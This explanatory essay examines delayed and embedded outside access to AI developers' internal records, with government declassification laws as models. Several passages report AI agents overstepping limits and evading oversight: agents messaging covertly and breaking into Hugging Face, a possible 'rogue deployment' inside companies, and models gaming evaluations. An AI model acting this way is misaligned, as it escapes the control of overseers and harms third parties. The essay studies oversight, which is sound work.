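# Delayed access for independent researchers to AI developers' internal records

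## What delayed access to AI developers' records is

Delayed access is an arrangement that lets independent researchers study an AI developer's internal records once a set time, called the delay period, has passed since the records were made. The developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build general-purpose AI models and keep most of the paperwork about them private. Internal records are the unpublished documents, messages, logs and data that a developer produces while building, testing and running a model. National archives treat government papers in much the same way, keeping files closed while the matters in them are still active and opening them to historians later.

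The readers would be independent researchers, meaning scholars or investigators whom the developer under study does not employ, pay or direct. Access need not extend to the general public, and researchers might be allowed to read a record but not copy it. For AI companies, this arrangement is still hypothetical. It assumes that a record soon loses most of its value to a competitor or an attacker but stays useful to anyone who wants to know whether the company decided well or told the truth. The drawback is that researchers may learn the answer too late to change anything.

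### The records

A large developer produces at least eight kinds of record that a scholar might want to see.

| Kind of record | Example |
|---|---|
| Training logs | The hour-by-hour history of a training run, with its settings and restarts |
| Data records | A list of the sources of the training text, with the licence for each |
| Evaluation results and transcripts | The score on a hacking test and the full text of every attempt |
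| Incident files | The engineers' account of how an AI agent came to delete a customer's files |
| Monitoring alerts | An automatic warning that an internal coding agent sent data to an unknown address |
| Launch decisions | The minutes of the meeting that approved a release |
| Staff messages | A tester's note to a manager objecting to the schedule |
| User conversations | A stored exchange in which someone asks a chatbot about chest pain |

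AI companies alone hold many of these records. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list user interaction logs, incident reports, internal evaluation metrics and data for fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour). They argue that outsiders can hardly verify a safety claim without them. They also reviewed generative AI research published by five companies and six US universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic papers dealt with high-stakes questions about real use, such as persuasion, medical advice or invented facts. Missing data cannot fully explain this, since the companies have the data and published the smaller share. Strauss and colleagues attribute that to commercial incentives.

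Records of launch decisions and staff messages show what people at a developer knew and chose, which testing the finished model cannot reveal. In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepted that rigorous inquiries could require access to "governance controls and design decisions" as well as to the model. It listed the main risks of outside access as legal liability for researchers, loss of trade secrets and security for the developer, and loss of privacy for the people in the data. A delay helps protect trade secrets and security but does much less for privacy. A conversation about chest pain is still nearly as private after five years, so user conversations would need other protection however long the delay.

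### The launch file

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a new model in March and keeps its records of the decision in a launch file. The file holds the safety test results, a training log, the minutes of the launch meeting and a note on a software flaw.

The test results include transcripts of a hacking exercise in which the model did better than anyone had expected. The model found a flaw, still unrepaired, in server software that thousands of companies use, and the note describes how to exploit it. The training log gives the settings of the run and the tricks that engineers used to keep it stable. The minutes record that the head of testing asked for two more weeks and that the product chief refused, with a rival's launch due the same month.

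The developer publishes a safety report on release day, truthfully stating that it tested the model extensively and judged it ready. Nobody outside the company learns that the testers wanted more time.

### What a delay buys and what it costs

The items in the launch file stay sensitive for different lengths of time. The planned release date is valuable to a competitor only until the release. The training tricks lose value more slowly, as rivals work them out or hire people who know them. The note on the flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix, which might take weeks or years. The minutes never had much commercial value, but they could embarrass the product chief for a long time.

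In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning on a small scale. They want companies to disclose facts about the models they use for their own research and engineering, including how such a model relates to the ones on public sale. Because early disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run, they suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators first and the public "after a short delay". This suggestion concerns one sort of fact and does not automatically apply to a whole training log. Nobody seems to have measured how fast such a log loses its value, and a method reused in the next model may stay valuable for as long as the company uses it.

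The other half of the argument is that records stay useful for judging decisions. I may find this more convincing than a company lawyer would, but it does not depend on sympathy.

Whether the March launch was reasonable depends on what the people who made the decision knew, and this is easier to assess later, when outsiders know whether the model caused harm. Outsiders can also use the records to check the developer's public claims. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company could understate its risks in a report if no outsider can examine the systems behind it. A company that expects scholars to compare its safety report with the transcripts in a few years has some reason to write the report carefully, though it is unclear how strong that reason would be in practice.

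The main weakness of delayed access is timing. If the launch file opens after three years, the developer may have withdrawn the model and released several successors, and the product chief may work elsewhere. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so acting early may lock in the wrong rules, and acting late may leave people exposed. Delayed records don't ease the shortage of early evidence because they only add evidence later.

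Findings from delayed access could still inform decisions about later models under certain conditions. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes of safety reporting in general that findings about an earlier model can stand in for findings about its successor if development is slow and continuous enough and the safety measures have some margin. Greenblatt was thinking of gaps of months. A gap of years makes those conditions much harder to meet, so delayed access is a poor substitute for checks at the time of release.

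### Other ways that information gets out

Testing before release can still stop a launch. Outside testers examine the model, in some cases as embedded evaluators who work inside the company for a while. Delayed access would come too late to stop a launch, but it would cover what the company did with the testers' findings and what the tests missed. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If the tests missed a danger, evidence of it would turn up later in incident files and monitoring alerts.

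AI developers write and publish safety reports, called system cards or model cards, around the time they release a model, and they choose what goes in them. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require large developers to publish such reports. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and material that would endanger the public or the model's security, but they would have to briefly identify and justify each redaction. A delay rule could set an end date for such redactions.

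Reports to regulators are faster and more candid, but scholars do not normally see them. Charnock and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act provides for confidential quarterly summaries. An official who read such a summary of the March launch would learn how the developer assessed the risk, but might never learn about the meeting.

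Lawsuits can force developers to disclose original documents, including staff messages. But courts order disclosure to decide a particular claim, the parties often have to keep what they receive confidential, and many cases settle before trial. Anthropic, for example, settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. Litigation also tends to follow visible harm. Strauss and colleagues treat cases such as the suits against Character.ai, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers, as early warnings of what research should examine. A launch that went badly wrong might end in court, but a scholar of safety decisions would also want to study launches that nearly went wrong, which probably would not.

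### What developers publish now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by university researchers, measures how much developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 indicators and found an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

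The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 average is not directly comparable with the latest one, because the researchers have since rewritten the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the same team, Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4 and Google was significantly late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

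Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the models' effects on society. They publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often leave out details outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores. A developer's transcripts and data records would help to settle doubts about the results.

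The index's indicators cover data, computing power, risk tests, usage policies and the organisation chart, but not the minutes of a launch decision or what staff wrote to each other beforehand. A developer could therefore score 100 without disclosing the dispute in the launch file.

Safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they plan to manage risks as their models improve, leave a similar gap because they don't show whether developers followed those plans. To check that for a particular launch, someone would have to read the developer's internal records of it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and note that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

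### Laws and proposals

No law appears to open AI developers' internal records to scholars after a delay, and nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for one. Some proposals include a delay, and some rules give scholars access to company data, but none combines the two.

Greenblatt's essay proposes the most similar delay. Greenblatt argues that companies rush their releases, so a report due before release will be hurried, and that much of the risk arises earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Greenblatt therefore favours quarterly disclosure, with rules for some unreleased models. For those models, regulators could let the company wait before publishing, which would give it time to decide what to disclose and make it less likely to reveal a coming product. Greenblatt thinks a wait of a few months is "probably acceptable unless AI progress has sped up massively".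 The proposal covers information that the company prepares for publication, and would not open internal records such as the minutes of a launch meeting.

The closest models for scholars' access come from social media. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) argues for laws that require AI companies to cooperate with important research they would rather decline, and cites the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States. The bill would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Neither measure was written for AI developers' records, and neither includes a delay.

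The *AI 2040 transparency plan* directly addresses when to release records and argues against waiting. It is part of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development. The plan would make almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs public immediately, while keeping model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and some training data secret. It warns that officials would otherwise have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. It also predicts that companies will race less if every competitor gets new methods at once. A delay would weaken this effect on racing because a developer would keep its advantage until its records were opened, which companies would see as the whole point of a delay. Whether immediate release is better depends on whether secrecy about methods does more harm by encouraging a race than good by keeping those methods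 from covert projects. The plan describes its own figures on leaks as very rough guesses.

A smaller literature discusses how to preserve old models. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research*, call for ways of retiring commercial models that respect developers' wish to restrict them but still allow research across versions. The essay *AI model history is being lost* warns that models which ran only on a company's own servers are disappearing from the historical record. At least one developer, Anthropic, has addressed the issue, in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Models are not internal records in the sense used here, but some research on the records requires them. A scholar who opens the launch file years later can read the transcripts of the hacking exercise,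 but can repeat the exercise only if the model still runs.

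## What outsiders are allowed to see now

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three outsiders read its internal records of a serious incident. Agents it was testing in July had found a way to message one another and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The three reported on the records on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes their terms of access in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, whose essay on quarterly disclosure came up earlier, works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and joined them on contract.

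This is probably the closest anyone has come to the kind of reading that delayed access would allow, except that the three arrived while OpenAI was still investigating.

### Six days on site

OpenAI first invited the team for two days at the end of July. After the team raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

The extra visits mattered because OpenAI supplied a different set of records on the third. On the first two visits the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that tends to over-represent the agents that broke in. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, each with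 the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). Many were millions of words or word-pieces long. The team also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. When they had only the smaller set, they thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent.

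The METR team could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so OpenAI staff fetched the data they asked for. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 of free credit to have one of OpenAI's models read the transcripts, and found that its help was often unreliable.

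OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said this period ran from when a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, but the team could not investigate either of these.

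Within those dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The seven questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. These omitted questions are more important for anyone who wants to judge OpenAI's decisions as well as its agents' conduct.

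The team had the right to describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The team states at the top of the report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." The noted redactions include some figures on the length of the transcripts, part of one agent's name, and some background on how the main model was trained and used. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others.

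Such a statement is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether the authors think it matters, but they still have to take the authors' word for it. The authors also admit they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Scholars with a legal right to read the same files in 2031 would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

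### METR's earlier reviews

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used those models themselves, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

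METR set up this exercise and negotiated the agreements for it, so the companies did not simply hire an assessor of their choice, though each had to agree to take part. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, says METR also prepared a private report on each company. These would interest a historian at least as much as the public report. For example, a private report might show that a company had been warned about a weakness in its monitoring, even if the company later denied it.

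The terms were tighter in June, when METR (2026) ran an ordinary test of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the model with and without its usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could post it. Two months later, for the Hugging Face report, OpenAI had a broad right to redact. A company with a right of approval can hold back a whole report, while redaction normally leaves the conclusions in place.

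METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

### The argument over who controls the findings

The Hugging Face incident made these terms a public issue. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

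The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, then set out what such promises should mean. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked that evaluators have full editorial control and pay that does not depend on their findings, and that companies take in several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, access and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also see what a senior employee doing the same work would see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

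The letter's signatories accepted redaction only through a "time-limited" process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The time limit seems to apply to how long a company may spend deciding what to redact. The letter doesn't make redactions expire after some years, as a delayed-access rule would. But the signatories wrote that embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, "additional, broader forms of access for independent researchers".

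OpenAI published its own list four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that it contained four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle is that a company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This creates a small delay, which is reasonable if the finding is an unfixed security hole.

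In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no instructions on how the evaluations should work.

Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that they wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in talks with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind the companies already use, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

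The companies said they worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

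Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

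These replies only partly contradict the anonymous sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers, and OpenAI confirmed that it would redact. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

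Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its basic design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

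METR is the only evaluator with such access so far. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

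Access like METR's might have covered the launch file in the earlier example. METR staff could probably have read the hacking transcripts and, if the company's risk team had them, the minutes in which the head of testing asked for two more weeks. But if a company lawyer had given advice at that meeting, the company could withhold part of the minutes as privileged.

Five days after the announcement, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning behaviour that goes against what their developers intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

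METR had also seen examples that the public version leaves out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is about as direct a test of the value of unpublished records as currently exists. METR was able to publish its unflattering judgement, but other researchers cannot check it because they cannot see the examples.

### OpenAI's four agreements

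OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord.

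The table lists the subject and material of each assessment. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

| Assessor | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour |
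| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, the documents that argue a model is safe |
| Goodfire | Faults and misalignment during training | The internal workings of models |

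METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, depends on further agreement.

The terms of access vary. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

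Under this agreement, the complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a delayed-access rule could someday open them to scholars. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI has said will cover how test results inform its decisions to release models. That is closer to the question raised by the launch file.

Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the agreements at length on his blog thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

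Under that rule, if the head of testing told an assessor about asking for two more weeks before the March launch, the assessor would need OpenAI's confirmation, or other evidence, to make it public. Access to the minutes would make the confirmation unnecessary, which is one reason documents matter as well as interviews.

Critics thought these arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise in September. OpenAI chooses or pre-approves the staff Apollo can speak to, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, the staff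 messaging tool. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly argues that a company is not facing an independent investigation if it can limit much of what an assessor investigates and offer each one different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

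OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak with staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The lack of Slack access is the most serious omission for this kind of research because staff messages are often the only record of a disagreement. Mowshowitz makes the related point on thezvi that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

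### Three dismissals

Employees who help outside investigators may also be taking a risk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

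The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi, and later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the assessors were negotiating at all, given Altman's earlier public statements.

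An outsider can't tell which account is right. The evidence that might settle it, such as the messages to METR and the findings of OpenAI's investigation, is in OpenAI's files. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI employees now have some cause to hesitate before speaking freely to an assessor. A scholar's sources would face less risk if the scholar were reading old documents by people who had since left the company, although some of them would still be working in the same industry.

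### What a published history can yield

OpenAI has also released one piece of its history to everyone. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), it published a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

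L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token given the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If its successor had a perplexity of 1.5, the loss would have fallen from about 0.69 to about 0.41.

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which the models had not seen in training. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, which predict how loss falls as developers use more computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

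Outsiders reached a significant conclusion about the pace of AI progress from a single series of numbers that OpenAI published. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, called the release an excellent sign. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish it, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

The example also illustrates a drawback of delayed access. With a three-year delay, researchers in November 2026 would have had figures only up to November 2023, and would have seen none of the acceleration until around 2029.

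### No right of access for scholars

All the access described here depended on the developer's consent. METR's list of joint assessments with companies goes back to March 2023, but outsiders have worked with a developer's internal records mainly since the middle of 2026. The OpenAI agreements are short pilots, and a developer could decline to renew any of these arrangements. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and others like it, and the case may lead to the release of some records, within the usual limits of litigation.

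The people given access so far come from a few organisations with expertise in testing models. Historians of technology, scholars of corporate decision-making, and researchers who want to check METR's conclusions against the same transcripts have no obvious way to get access. The agreements also don't give anyone a right to return to the material later. When Apollo's four months end, its two reports will be public, but the training records and interview notes behind them will not, and a scholar who wants to see those materials in 2031 will have to ask OpenAI.

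## Choosing a legal model: laws that open government records

Many countries have laws that eventually open official files, so historians of government depend less on the goodwill of whoever holds the records. These laws follow three basic designs: an agency must answer when someone requests a record, a record opens when it reaches a certain age, or the legislature orders the release of everything on one subject. The laws were not written with AI companies in mind, but they already cover a small part of what a scholar might want, because AI developers now send some documents to governments. Anyone drafting a delayed-access rule would probably start by copying one of these laws.

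### Access on request

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, lets any person ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to decide, a deadline that agencies often miss. It must release everything that no exemption covers and cite an exemption for each passage it cuts. If it refuses, the requester can appeal to the head of the agency and then sue. A federal judge then reviews the refusal afresh, and the agency must justify withholding the record.

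FOIA has nine exemptions. The most relevant to AI cover classified information, material that another statute protects, trade secrets and confidential business information, officials' internal deliberations, and personal privacy. Amendments in 2016 ended the protection for deliberations once a record is 25 years old, but the exemption for business information has no such limit. An official's memo about an AI company written in 2026 may therefore become available in 2051 while the company document attached to it is still withheld.

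Companies can also object to the release of their confidential filings. A 1987 executive order generally requires an agency to notify the company before releasing a filing that someone has requested, and the company can go to court to stop the release.

Access on request works best for people who already know roughly what they are looking for. In the launch-file example, no outsider would have thought to request the minutes, even from an agency that held a copy.

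It is also labour-intensive. In fiscal 2024, agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff whose main job was declassification, according to the *Annual Report to the President of the United States* from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the US National Archives that oversees government secrecy. Of these, 539 worked on FOIA requests and 390 on records due to open by age.

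### Opening by age

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the rules for classified information in the United States. An official who classifies a document must normally set a date when the classification ends. This date can be up to 25 years away (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

If the document has permanent historical value, it loses its classification on 31 December of the year in which it turns 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. This default is the design's main strength, since under FOIA a record stays closed if officials do nothing. The default matters because officials consider classifying information safe and easy, and reducing secrecy risky and unrewarding, according to a series of high-level panels described in *State Secrecy, Archival Negligence, and the End of History* (Connelly, 2018).

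At least a year before the deadline, an agency that wants to keep information closed for longer must describe it, explain why it needs protection, and propose a date or a verifiable event for its release. The agency must also show that release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected to" cause one of nine kinds of harm, such as exposing a human source, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, or revealing a current weakness in infrastructure. Most of these exemptions expire at 50 years, but a few can last 75 years or longer.

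The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A company's product chief would probably want to keep meeting minutes closed to prevent embarrassment.

Declassification has two limits that would matter a good deal for AI. First, records without permanent historical value can stay classified until the agency destroys them, so whether a scholar ever sees them can depend on an archivist's early judgement about what is worth keeping. Second, FOIA's exemptions for business information and privacy still apply after declassification, so somebody has to check the file before releasing it.

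In *The American Archivist*, James David (2013) studied the automatic declassification programme that began in 1995. He found that agencies had not reviewed all the records by the original deadline or by later ones, and that the 2009 order pushed one deadline back again. He also credited the order with improvements, including a National Declassification Center where agencies work through the backlog together.

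One cause of delay is that a single document often contains information from several agencies, each of which wants to review it. Under the 2009 order, an agency that fails to answer a referral from the center within a year loses its right to object. A rule for AI records would need a similar deadline, because a launch file might contain material from a cloud provider, a customer and an outside tester.

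Software could take over some of the review. In *History Lab AI*, Connelly, Hicks and Chimicles report that their machine-learning model predicted with 93% accuracy whether a document was classified. At that rate, it would misjudge 7,000 of every 100,000 documents, so people would still have to check at least the dangerous categories. A model trained on officials' past decisions will also learn their excessive caution.

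The UK's Public Records Act 1958 instead requires departments to select the records worth keeping permanently, under the supervision of the National Archives, and transfer them to an archive by the time they are 20 years old. The public originally gained access after 50 years. Parliament cut this to 30 years in 1967, and a 2010 law cut it to 20, phased in over about ten years from 2013. A department that wants to keep a file longer needs approval from the minister responsible for the archives, who decides with help from an advisory council. Once transferred, a file is open to the public unless an exemption in the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 still covers it.

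This system relies on departments to disclose which records they hold. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans whom the colonial government had detained in the 1950s, the Foreign Office acknowledged that it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies. It should have transferred or formally retained them decades earlier.

### The US appeals panel

Anyone in the United States can also ask an agency to review a particular classified document, without waiting until it is 25 years old. The agency has one year to decide and 180 days to answer an internal appeal. If it refuses or misses a deadline, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP).

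ISCAP's members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can vote on its own documents. Although the panel is hardly independent, it overrules agencies at least in part most of the time. In its first two years, it declassified all or part of 81 out of 96 documents, according to the White House's *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Documents* (1998). Of the 3,168 documents it decided on between 1996 and 2019, it released 32% in full and 43% in part, and left 25% closed, according to ISCAP's *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019).

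In fiscal 2017 it fully upheld the agency only 7% of the time, according to *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group.

These figures show that a second reader often disagrees with the first, even when both work for the government and apply the same rules. They do not show that three-quarters of all secrets are unnecessary, because people appeal when they think they can win, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) finds that a small group of experienced researchers brings most of the appeals. There is no obvious reason to expect a company reviewing its own files to be less protective than an agency.

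The panel's weakness is speed. Unredacted reports that it received 577 new appeals and made 50 decisions in fiscal 2017. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) acknowledges that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026. At 50 decisions a year, clearing them would take more than 24 years, even with no new appeals. In August 2026 the panel also released 38 documents from the files of a senior Hoover-era FBI official, in case 2008-026.

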